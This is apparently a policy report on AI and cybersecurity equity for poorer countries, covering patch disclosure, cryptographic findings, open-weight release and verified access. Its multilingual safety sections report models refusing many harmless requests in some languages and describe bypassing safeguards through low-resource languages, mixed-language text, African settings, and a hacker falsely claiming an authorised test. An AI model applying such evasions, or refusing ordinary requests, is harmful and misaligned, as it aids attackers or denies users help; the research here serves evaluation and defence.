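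VulnCheck has a better case that the reports overload maintainers. It found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner because the issues weren't vulnerabilities. They had confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. KIberblick cites a comparison in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The 33,000 serious flaws may therefore include many that maintainers would consider less urgent.

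Overload can also lead maintainers to make flaws public sooner. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because it was receiving so many. Attackers can read about those flaws as soon as the maintainers can, so a hospital that updates slowly has no time to catch up before they become public.

In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic refused to release details. The November figures are better, but most reported open-source flaws still lack a patch, and outsiders still can't check the partners' much larger total.

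### Who pays for installation

Suppose a health ministry runs medical records software in 1,000 clinics, and a technician needs three hours per clinic, including travel, to install and test an update. One update a month would take 36,000 hours a year, so the ministry would have to pay about 20 full-time technicians even though the updates are free.

Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, told journalists in Brussels that governments should "recognize that patching costs money" and make sure they have room for it in their budgets, according to The Next Web's *IMF chief warns advanced AI models like Mythos*. She added that advanced economies must find a way to help the developing world defend itself, because attackers will use any big weakness in a connected financial system. There is no world cybersecurity organisation, and she found it hard to imagine one in the current geopolitical environment.

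This appeal to rich countries' self-interest works better for banks than for clinics, since an attack on a clinic's records might harm nobody abroad.

Most of the money that AI companies have offered is for producing patches rather than installing them. Atlantic Council describes $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies to help open-source maintainers sort the reports they receive and fix the flaws. These grants and Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund could produce more patches for the ministry's technicians to install, but neither pays the technicians.

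### When publishing a patch raises the risk

Because attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch, a country gains from publication only if it patches enough of its systems.

Let *p*₀ be the chance that attackers exploit the flaw in a given system over the next year if nobody publishes a patch, and *p*₁ the chance for an unpatched system once the patch is public. Let *s* be the country's patched share. If patched systems are safe from this flaw, the country's average risk after publication is (1 − *s*) × *p*₁. The country gains when that is lower than *p*₀, which is when

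*s* > 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates.

| Assumption | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | Patched share needed to gain | Risk in a country that patches 90% | Risk in a country that patches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers seldom find the flaw themselves | 10% | 60% | 83% | Falls from 10% to 6% | Rises from 10% to 42% |
| AI helps them find unpublished flaws | 50% | 60% | 17% | Falls from 50% to 6% | Falls from 50% to 42% |
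| AI also helps them exploit published ones | 50% | 90% | 44% | Falls from 50% to 9% | Rises from 50% to 63% |

In the first row, the same patch makes one country safer and more than quadruples the risk in the other. In the second row both gain, but the country that patches 30% has the same 42% risk as in the first row, and gains only because its risk without a patch is much higher. The third row matters because attackers can use AI to study patches as well as to search for unknown flaws. If AI helps them equally with both, so that *p*₀ and *p*₁ rise in proportion, the threshold doesn't change.

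Most flaws are much less dangerous than these. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic. Lower chances of exploitation reduce the harm but don't change the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of *p*₀ to *p*₁. If the chances were 0.1% and 0.6%, the risk for the country that patches 30% would rise from 0.1% to 0.42%.

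Publication can also lower the total risk while harming the people who are worst protected. Suppose 900 million people live in countries that patch 90% of their systems and 100 million in countries that patch 30%. Using the first row's figures, publication lowers the average risk from 10% to 9.6% but raises the risk for the 100 million to 42%. Someone who counted only the total risk would favour publication, but it would fail Hansson's test.

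The speed of patching matters as much as the final share of systems patched. If a country patches at a steady pace and the risk is spread evenly over the year, it has to patch every system within about four months to break even in the first row. A country that takes six months is worse off for that year, even though it eventually patches every system. If attackers strike mostly in the first weeks, even four months may be too slow.

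The model leaves out several things that could change the result:

- Attackers may find the flaw anyway, so keeping a patch secret doesn't hold *p*₀ at 10% for long.
- A hospital can sometimes block an attack without the patch, for example by taking a server off the public internet.
- Patching the national payment system does more good than patching a hundred office computers, but the patched share counts every system equally.
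- An infected computer can give attackers a way into others nearby, so one hospital's risk depends on what its neighbours install.
- A patch can fail or bring in a new flaw, a danger that The Hacker News also notes for patches written by AI.

Getting more facilities patched before attackers can study the patch would be better than withholding patches, which would leave every country exposed to anyone who already knew of the flaw. The 13 organisations that supported OpenMRS version 3 served about 3,000 facilities. If they received a patch privately a week before its release, they could test it and prepare their clinics to install it on the first day. Any of them could leak the patch, but vetting 13 organisations is easier than vetting 3,000 facilities.

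### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

Some weaknesses can't be repaired with a single patch. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) revealed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics, every system that uses the affected methods has to switch to different ones. The findings do not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, so suitable replacements already exist.

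The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, but brought forward their own systems' switch to post-quantum methods by several years, to the first half of 2027.

Anthropic publishes some of this work. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern methods that people rely on now, so the case for keeping them secret is much stronger.

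Others besides the US government learned more than the public. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare received a briefing, and that eight technology companies endorsed official US guidance on 2 December. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) found that the NSA aimed its guidance mainly at sensitive US government networks and their contractors. The joint statement does not mention telling any other government.

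A ministry in a poorer country can start replacing its cryptography without knowing the details of the attack, but it needs to know what to replace first. Vague warnings therefore do the most harm to organizations with the fewest staff. A company with hundreds of engineers can respond to a vague warning by replacing everything, but a ministry with two engineers may waste a year on systems that were never at risk.

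Naming the affected methods would also show attackers where to search, and a country that takes years to switch would be exposed the longest. But some of this information may already be public. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both main methods of web encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Soghoian also cites two security experts who pointed to one widely used type of elliptic curve. If they are right, withholding its name from central banks in Ghana or Bangladesh does little to hinder a capable attacker.

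A fairer approach would release the information in stages. The companies and the US government have already told everyone to switch. Next, they could confidentially give the names of the affected methods to national response teams, central banks and the makers of equipment that poorer countries use, with advice on what to replace first. Countries without a working team could get the same advice through a regional body or a payments network. The names should become public on a date set in advance, or sooner if they leak. The details of the attacks could stay secret until most critical systems have switched, including those in slower countries.

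Briefing so many bodies would increase the risk of a leak. But the present arrangement is also risky, because the NSA collects foreign intelligence as well as protecting American networks, and in the WannaCry case it kept a flaw secret for its own use. There is no public evidence that it is exploiting the new findings, but a government that might be a target still has reason to want a warning that doesn't depend on the NSA. The UN norm on sharing information about remedies supports such warnings, although the US could argue that its public call to switch already satisfies the norm.

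The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser set out her view in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) the day before the joint statement, and the companies cited her in it. She supports care in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use, particularly when people need time to assess and repair them, but opposes slowing the research itself because mathematical discoveries can't be contained "within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories". This is also a reason not to keep the warning within a few institutions for long. If a rival laboratory could find the same weakness next year, a bank in Malawi needs to start replacing its systems before then.

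How long secrecy remains reasonable depends on who has to act. A weakness that does not immediately threaten a company finishing its switch in mid-2027 could be serious for a hospital finishing in 2032. Attackers can also record encrypted messages now and read them later if they learn to break the encryption, so medical and identity records may already need better protection.

Soghoian warns that a rushed switch to new encryption will be more expensive than a planned one and can take important systems offline. It could also exclude people with old equipment. If a bank turns off its old encryption before its customers' phones can use the new kind, those customers lose access to their accounts, and people with the oldest phones are often the least able to replace them.

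## Do the safeguards in AI models work in the languages of poorer countries?

Many AI models' safeguards work less well in Chichewa, Malawi's most widely spoken language, than in English, although the gap is now small in a few of the best models. Safeguards should otherwise be the easiest safety benefit to share, because they come with a public AI product, while patches and warnings need someone to act on them. A clinic in Malawi that pays for a chatbot gets the chatbot's refusals and misuse filters without hiring a technician.

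### Why safeguards weaken across languages

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on examples and on people's ratings of its answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, found that most safety methods and tests were built mainly for English and a few other languages with plenty of text. What a model learns from English examples carries over to another language only if the model has linked the two well, which is harder for low-resource languages, those with little digital text to learn from. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource. The 12 South Asian languages tested in *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) have more than 1.2 billion speakers, but all of them are short of good text and safety tests compared with English.

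Script can matter too. Models split Amharic, which has its own script, into tokens much less efficiently than languages in the Latin alphabet. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) suspect that this makes Amharic harder for models to understand. People also mix languages, such as Hindi and English, within a message, but most safety tests use one language at a time.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that harmful requests could still be detected from a model's internal activity, even in languages where the model often failed to refuse them. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili usually produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal that they produced in English. If models already represent the harm internally, developers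 may be able to repair the link between that representation and refusal without teaching the whole language again.

### Four experiments from 2025

In *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026), Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee bring together four lines of experiments that they and their colleagues published in 2025.

| What they tested | Languages or cultures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3,150 harmful or borderline prompts, on open-weight models including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Ten languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Javanese | Far more unsafe answers in low-resource languages and non-Latin scripts |
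| Harmful requests in mixed-language text | Several, including Hindi and Arabic | Harmful answers rose from about 9% in English to about 69%, and above 90% in some cases |
| Questions on 11 topics such as religion, migration and corruption | 11 cultures | Models that passed ordinary toxicity tests gave answers that local reviewers found harmful |
| Factual corrections made in English | Eight languages | Corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada |

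The 69% figure comes mostly from requests that researchers reworded for the test, so it doesn't measure how often an ordinary Hindi speaker gets a harmful answer. The researchers did see similar failures in messages that real users had written. The paper gives no sample size or breakdown by model for the figure. The last row may matter more to a clinic, because a developer who corrects dangerous medical advice in English could wrongly assume that Tamil speakers get the correction too.

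### The joint test that included Swahili

AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the EU ran a larger test in the months before February 2025. They gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to override a model's safeguards. Human reviewers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

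On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The institutes did not reveal which model was which. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but their results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English. On privacy, reviewers found the English answers worse than those in several other languages.

In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a category of harm, so which model a Swahili speaker used probably mattered more than whether they used it in Swahili or English. Both models were weakest against attempts to override their safeguards. At least one gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Swahili, Japanese and Korean, so speakers of rich countries' languages are affected too.

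Kenya's team scored the Swahili answers and wrote the analysis. But according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the test. The exercise would be of little help if Kenya's health ministry wanted to know about a different model. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues more generally that countries unable to test imported systems depend on evidence produced elsewhere.

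### Harmful answers and useless ones

A safeguard can fail by letting a harmful answer through or by blocking a harmless request. A model can also misinterpret the question. A nurse who asks about a safe dose and gets a refusal or an answer about something else is left without help, even though the model has produced nothing dangerous.

Akinode and colleagues sent harmful requests to 16 models in English and six African languages, and counted misunderstandings separately from harmful answers. Harmful answers rose from 16% in English to 17% in the African languages, while clear refusals fell from 78% to 63% and replies that neither refused nor helped rose from 6% to 20%. The models often hadn't understood the requests in African languages, so counting only harmful answers would overstate how well the safeguards work in those languages.

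Models may give more harmful answers as they get better at a language. On one set of requests in Amharic, the share of harmful answers rose from 13% with Grok-3 to 18% with the newer Grok-4.3, even though the combined share of harmful and off-target answers fell from 63% to 46%.

Refusals of harmless requests vary widely between models. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri gave ten models 500 prompts in each of 12 languages. A quarter of the prompts were harmless, and the models together refused between 4% and 9% of those. But one small model, Mistral-7B, refused 61.6% of them in Punjabi. Across all the prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 gave fewer unsafe answers than GPT-4o mini (2.6% compared with 20.7%) but refused more often (27% compared with 16%).

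Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report that only 12.8% of prompts got the same safety label in all 12 languages. This figure makes the labels sound less consistent than they are, because a single mismatch counts as disagreement. If each of the other 11 translations independently had an 83% chance of matching the first, all 12 would agree only about 13% of the time.

### How norms and translation affect the scores

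In the joint test, models answering in French, Korean, Japanese or Farsi often avoided a blunt no, which would be impolite in those languages, so a scorer looking for a direct refusal could miss an indirect one. An AI judge also marked a Swahili answer as not a refusal, even though it began "Samahani, siwezi" (sorry, I can't).

Most large tests rely on AI judges, which are cheap. Akinode and colleagues checked their AI judge against native speakers on 1,500 answers. It agreed with the majority of speakers 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic, so small differences between languages in such tests are weak evidence that the safeguards work better in one language than another.

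Translating safety tests causes further errors. A literal translation may keep English names or include questions about a law that doesn't exist where the language's speakers live. Tests can also miss local dangers. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a case in which an open-weight OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A translated American test would be unlikely to cover those products.

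Giving a harmful request an African setting can weaken a model's safeguards more than translating it into an African language. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 3% of the original requests in English and to an average of 15% in seven African languages. When Akinode and colleagues rewrote the requests with African places and institutions, the rates were 23% in English and 28% in the African languages. The rewritten requests weren't exact equivalents, so some may have been harder to recognise as harmful. Still, the result suggests that better translation alone would not solve much of the problem.

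### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Yong, Menghini and Bach found in 2023 that harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past a leading model's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. The best recent models do far better. The table shows the number of harmful answers to 100 directly translated requests in a test by Akinode and colleagues.

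| Model | English | Swahili | Chichewa | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 11 | 47 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7 | 9 | 29 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 0 | 8 | 14 | 30 |

With 100 requests and an imperfect judge, a difference of a few points could be chance, but the gap between Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.8 in Chichewa is too large to explain that way. Haiku is Anthropic's small, cheap model, and the version tested is older than Opus 4.8, so both size and age may have contributed to the gap. People with little money are more likely to use the cheaper model.

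Newer tests show a similar split. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score how safely models handled prompts in ten African languages, which native speakers had checked. Out of 100, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.7 and 87.8. The small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. The judge was another GPT-5.6 model, which may have favoured Luna, but that can't explain Llama's 44-point gap.

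Smaller studies also find that the gap depends on the model. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), GPT-4o mini gave harmful answers 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did no worse in Yoruba than in English. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to none of 75 English prompts but to 35 of 375 prompts (9.3%) in five other languages. An automatic filter scored these answers, so that rate is rough.

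### What the remedies cost and achieve

Banerjee and colleagues describe a repair that adjusts only about 3% of a model's parameters, the ones most responsible for harmful answers in a given language. It improved safety in all ten languages they tested without reducing general ability. Another repair, for mixed-language text, recovered about 80% of the lost safety without full retraining. If it reversed the same share of the rise in harmful answers from 9% in English to 69%, the rate would fall to about 21%, still more than twice the English rate.

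Developers can also put a separate filter, called a guard model, in front of the main model, though a criminal who runs an open-weight model can leave it out. Some guard models cover as many as 119 languages, but their training data rely heavily on machine translation from English. Azime and colleagues trained a guard model on African-language data that did about as well as models up to 30 times larger, and it is small enough for organisations with little computing power to run. They also retrained a small general model, Tiny Aya Earth, to answer or refuse requests appropriately, which raised its score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages from 75.5 to 86.8 out of 100.

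Lemofouet and colleagues report that 40,000 carefully filtered training examples in Hindi worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Translating a message into English and checking the translation is even cheaper, and it usually beat multilingual filters at spotting toxic text in low-resource languages. However, adapting a model to a new language can weaken its safeguards even when all the training text is harmless, so a local team that improves a model's Chichewa needs to test its safety again.

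The main expense is often people's time. Azime and colleagues had three native speakers check the material in each language, and smaller languages may have few trained reviewers. In the *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, backed by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, a third of the material is in Swahili and 95% is in just eight languages, which do not include Chichewa. Segun and colleagues want their early warning system tested in at least 25 African languages.

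### Is it fair to charge the same price for a weaker safeguard?

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, acknowledged in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with few resources. Yet a clinic in Malawi pays the same price per token as one in Ohio. It may pay more per question in some languages, because models split some scripts into more tokens.

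A seller could argue that it can't afford equal safeguards in every language. If it would cost $200,000 to bring Chichewa up to the English standard, and the seller earns $50,000 a year from Chichewa speakers, a law requiring equality might lead it to block Chichewa altogether. A clinic using the model in Chichewa would then lose a useful tool or switch to a free model with weaker safeguards. This is a good reason not to demand identical performance everywhere.

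Sellers should still warn buyers when a model's safeguards may not work in some languages. One of the two models in the joint test officially listed only English as a supported language. Buyers need that kind of detail, not just a general claim of safety, to know to keep the model away from medical questions in Swahili. Running a few hundred test prompts in each major language costs little compared with building a frontier model, and the seller could publish separate rates for harmful answers, wrongful refusals and misunderstandings.

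A discount would be a less satisfactory remedy. It could compensate the clinic for a worse product, but patients who get the wrong dose and victims of fraud planned with the model's help never agreed to accept weaker safeguards for a lower price. The fraud victims may live in any country. Criminals can use whichever language has the weakest safeguards, so sellers have reason to strengthen those safeguards even where they have few customers.

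How much a developer owes its customers beyond a warning should depend on what it would cost to fix the safeguards and what the developer has already achieved. When safeguards failed in nearly every low-resource language, a developer could plausibly say that nobody knew how to do better. That excuse is weaker now that the safeguards in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 work almost as well in Chichewa as in English. A developer that has solved most of the problem in its expensive model should at least try to do the same in its cheap one, or tell customers in Malawi that it hasn't. For languages with too few paying users to cover the cost, public funding for test sets and training data would help every developer, including those whose models are free to download.

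## Would wider access protect poorer countries or help attackers?

A developer could release a new model to everyone at once instead of choosing who gets early access. A clinic in Malawi could then use it on the same day as a bank in New York. If the developer also published the model's parameters, no company or government could later take it away. Broad release would address poorer countries' complaints that they wait longest and that foreigners can cut them off. But criminals would get the model on the same day too, so broad release is fair only if the clinic ends up safer.

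### Saxe's case for wide release

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks wide release makes people safer. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Attackers and defenders can use the same model, so its effect depends on who adopts it, how they use it and how fast.
2. Defenders far outnumber attackers and have far more computing power. They also control the software under attack and can check it with AI before releasing it.
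3. Defenders may gain more from AI. A skilled team of attackers can already break into any organisation it wants, while defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools.
4. Attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, whose developers can monitor and block them. Open-weight models are only a few months behind, and attackers can strip out their safeguards.
5. Restricting closed models therefore takes tools mainly from defenders. Developers should offer these models widely, watch for abuse and respond quickly.

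Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He accepts that this would help some attackers, but he worries more about democracies running their servers on models that the Chinese government indirectly controls. His argument is about rivalry between the United States and China, and an African government might be equally wary of both.

The second step is the weakest when applied to poorer countries. Even if defenders outnumber attackers worldwide, an attacker anywhere can reach a clinic in Malawi, and a New York bank's security staff will not defend it. Most of the defenders who control widely used software are its makers, and many of them already had early access.

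Obscure systems may also lose some of their protection. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out that attackers can use AI against niche or custom-built systems that once took too much manual work to attack. A tax system that only one country uses may have been safe partly because few criminals would spend weeks studying it.

### What British officials saw in the autumn

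Saxe wrote in July that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up existing methods, and that the crisis some had predicted had not arrived. This still seemed right at the start of November. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing flaws at a surging rate, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

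On 24 November, however, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using software, designed for authorised test attacks, that lets a model search for weaknesses and exploit them largely by itself. They combined it with cheap open-weight models or access bought from illegal resellers. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October.

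Both reports could be right. If criminals who would have attacked anyway are switching to AI, AI-assisted attacks can rise without a similar rise in the total number of attacks.

The use of open-weight models supports Saxe's fourth step, but the resold access counts against it, because some attackers evidently use closed models through other people's accounts. Others don't need to hide behind someone else's account. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who told two closed models that he was carrying out an authorised test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Claude Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Saxe's remedy, wide access with monitoring, would have done little to stop him. Under a system of verified access, the provider could have asked him for proof that the test was authorised.

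The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, and that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. So keeping the strongest models from criminals would probably not have stopped these attacks, and most of the victims could have protected themselves without such a model. Saxe's own list of things to fix includes exposed administration pages, logins without a second check and old software with known flaws, and a competent technician could handle most of these.

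This is worse for poorer countries than for Britain. A hospital that has nobody to do the basic work will have more of these weaknesses, and attackers can now search for them with little effort. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that an attacker named a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked a model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw that let it insert commands into a database, the same type of flaw that AISLE found in OpenEMR. Argentina is not one of the poorer countries, but clinics in many of them run similar software.

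AI-driven attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now. But this helps only organisations where someone reads the logs.

### What Moonshot's cuts to Kimi achieved

Publishing a model's parameters would do less harm if developers could first remove its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test of the model's ability to exploit real software flaws.

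| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts and not released | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival | 85.7% |

Cutting training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Britain's AISI found that the released version still matched Claude Mythos 5 on three of the institute's simulated networks. This case does not show that a developer can make a powerful open-weight model safe to publish.

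One company's restraint also achieves little if criminals can download a rival's higher-scoring model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no widely adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's parameters. It proposes basing each model's openness on tests of its risk, which would help only if developers in both China and the United States accepted the limits.

A well-funded attacker may be able to train the removed skills back into a model. ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, an interview with Saxe, covers how states will adapt open-weight models such as Kimi into cyber weapons. Removing these skills also makes a model less useful to defenders, because writing a working exploit is one way to confirm that a flaw is real.

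### What a hospital with one technician would gain

Open-weight models have also helped defenders. The AI company Hugging Face ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers to investigate an attack, according to CEPA's *Cybersecurity: Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*. But the company had computers and experts that a district hospital lacks.

The price of using a model is becoming a smaller obstacle. In July, AISI estimated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. A health ministry that ran one test of that size on each of 20 systems every month would pay about $20,400, $11,000 or $290 a year, depending on the model.

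Running a large model independently is much more expensive. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot's Hugging Face page for the model. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of about 20 NVIDIA H200 chips, which are among the costlier parts of a data centre. A ministry could instead rent the model from a hosting company, but that company could then see the ministry's data or cut off its access.

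Staff time is a bigger constraint. Suppose the hospital's technician can spend 40 hours a month on security. Each of the model's findings takes half an hour to check, and half of them are false alarms. Fixing a real flaw takes another two hours. Each fix then takes three hours on average, including the half hour spent on a false alarm.

| Help for the hospital | Flaws fixed per month |
|---|---|
| A model with 50% false alarms | 13 |
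| A perfect model whose findings need no checking | 20 |
| The first model and a second technician with 160 hours a month | 66 |

Under these assumptions, the technician fixes 13 flaws whether the model reports 30 or 300, so a second technician adds far more than a perfect model does. A better model could still help by picking out the 13 most dangerous flaws, which might matter more than the number fixed.

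Someone also needs the authority to make the changes. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, that challenges Saxe's third step. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually has few consequences. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, and success is hard to measure. A person therefore has to assess each change and take responsibility for it.

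At the district hospital, that person may not be the technician. The ministry may control the disease-reporting server, and a supplier may control the laboratory equipment. The hospital could agree with them in advance on which changes it can make alone, such as taking an administration page off the public internet, and which need approval, such as upgrading the records system. Chismon's advice to start with low-risk tasks, like summarising warnings for a human analyst, would suit a small team.

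Earlier automated tools had mixed effects for similar reasons. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, attackers and serious defenders both adopted programs such as Metasploit when they became widely available in the 2000s, but human skill still mattered. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) doubt that "trailing-edge organizations", which have old software and too few security staff, will benefit from AI as much as better-equipped companies. Many hospitals in poorer countries would fit this description.

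Their argument is plausible, but a trial would be better evidence. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so tests on them can't show what a hospital would gain. A ministry could randomly assign 60 similar hospitals to get a model, a model plus a few hours of a remote analyst's time each month, or no extra help. After six months, it could compare how many known flaws were still exposed to the internet and how many outages the attempted fixes had caused. If hospitals with a model alone did hardly better than those given no extra help, donors should pay for analysts before more accounts.

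### Four designs for verified access

Verified access could give poorer countries stronger models than the ones criminals can download, while keeping some control over misuse. Hospitals could each apply directly, a regional team could act for several states, or security firms could use the models on their behalf. Developers could also reserve a share of access for poorer countries, whichever route they use.

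| Design | Identity checks | Monitoring | Cost | Possible misuse by a government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual applications | Every body needs its own papers | The developer sees each account | Each body needs skilled staff | An interior ministry can apply too |
| Regional response team | The developer checks the team, which checks those it serves | The developer and member states | Members share staff and fees | A member may pressure the team or spy on a neighbour |
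| Security firms | The developer checks the firm, which checks its clients | The developer sees the firm's use | Someone must pay the firm's fees | A ministry may hire the firm to spy |
| Reserved share | Whoever allocates the share must check recipients | Depends on the route | Developers or donors pay | Officials may steer access to favoured agencies |

Individual applications give a capable hospital the most independence. But a ministry with 1,000 clinics might need a separate set of documents for each, and a public clinic may not have its own registration number. The developer would also have to judge from abroad whether an unfamiliar agency protects hospitals or watches dissidents.

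Monitoring raises a privacy problem. With limited exceptions, Anthropic requires participants in its verification programme to let it retain their data to look for misuse. A health ministry should therefore keep patient records out of its prompts or use test data. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which would help ministries that can manage such a system.

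A regional response team could spare small hospitals most of this work. It would know local institutions better than a foreign developer does, and a few skilled analysts could check findings for several countries. Under Anthropic's current rules, however, approval covers only an organisation's own systems, and working for customers requires a separate approval. A regional team serving hospitals in five states would probably need that second approval, so developers should create a simple approval category for public teams that protect other organisations.

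Such a team would need safeguards against misuse by its own member states. It could require written consent from the owner of each system it tests and give every member state a record of the systems tested. Consent would not always prevent abuse, because a government that owns the national telephone company could authorise a test of the network and use it to find a journalist. The rules should also ban searches of personal devices and private messages, and an auditor from outside the region should check the logs in case member states tolerate each other's abuses.

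Security firms could start soonest, since Anthropic already lets them apply to use the model for clients and aims to decide within about a week. Hiring a firm would suit a hospital that has no security experts. Clients receive only the finished results, so a government could hire a firm without getting access to the model itself. But firms will look for clients who can pay, so without a subsidy they would probably serve banks before clinics. A country that relied only on foreign firms would also gain few skills of its own.

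Whichever route a country uses, criminals may try to buy its accounts, since they already buy resold access. Developers could tie each account to named staff and look for sudden changes in use. If a small clinic used a hundred times its normal tokens overnight, the developer could pause the account and call the clinic. Legitimate use might also jump during an emergency, so a regional team could vouch for the clinic.

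A regional team that hires local security firms seems the best starting point for most of the poorest countries. Hospitals with enough staff could still apply directly. The team could also rent computers to run an open-weight model as a backup, so hospitals would keep some protection if a developer or its government cut off access to the stronger model.

### What vaccines suggest about a reserved share

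The World Health Organization's pandemic agreement offers a model for reserving a share of access. Under the text that governments adopted in May 2025, participating drug companies would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic emergency. They would donate at least 10% of their production and reserve the rest of the 20% for the WHO at affordable prices. The WHO would distribute the supplies according to risk and need, with particular attention to developing countries.

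The share comes from production as it happens, so recipients don't have to wait until richer buyers have finished. A similar rule for AI would apply from the day a developer opened a new model to its first partners. Project Glasswing had about 200 organisations after its June expansion, so 20% would have meant about 40 places, at least 20 of them free. The same rule would have set aside $200 million of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment for poorer countries, including at least $100 million as a gift.

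The vaccine scheme is still a weak precedent, because the agreement has been adopted but is not in force. Governments left the detailed terms to an annex, which they must adopt before countries can sign the agreement. Then 60 countries must ratify it. Companies would take part through contracts with the WHO. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025, so a similar treaty on AI might not bind the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. Developers could sign contracts without their government, but it could still stop them from delivering, as the export order of June 2026 showed.

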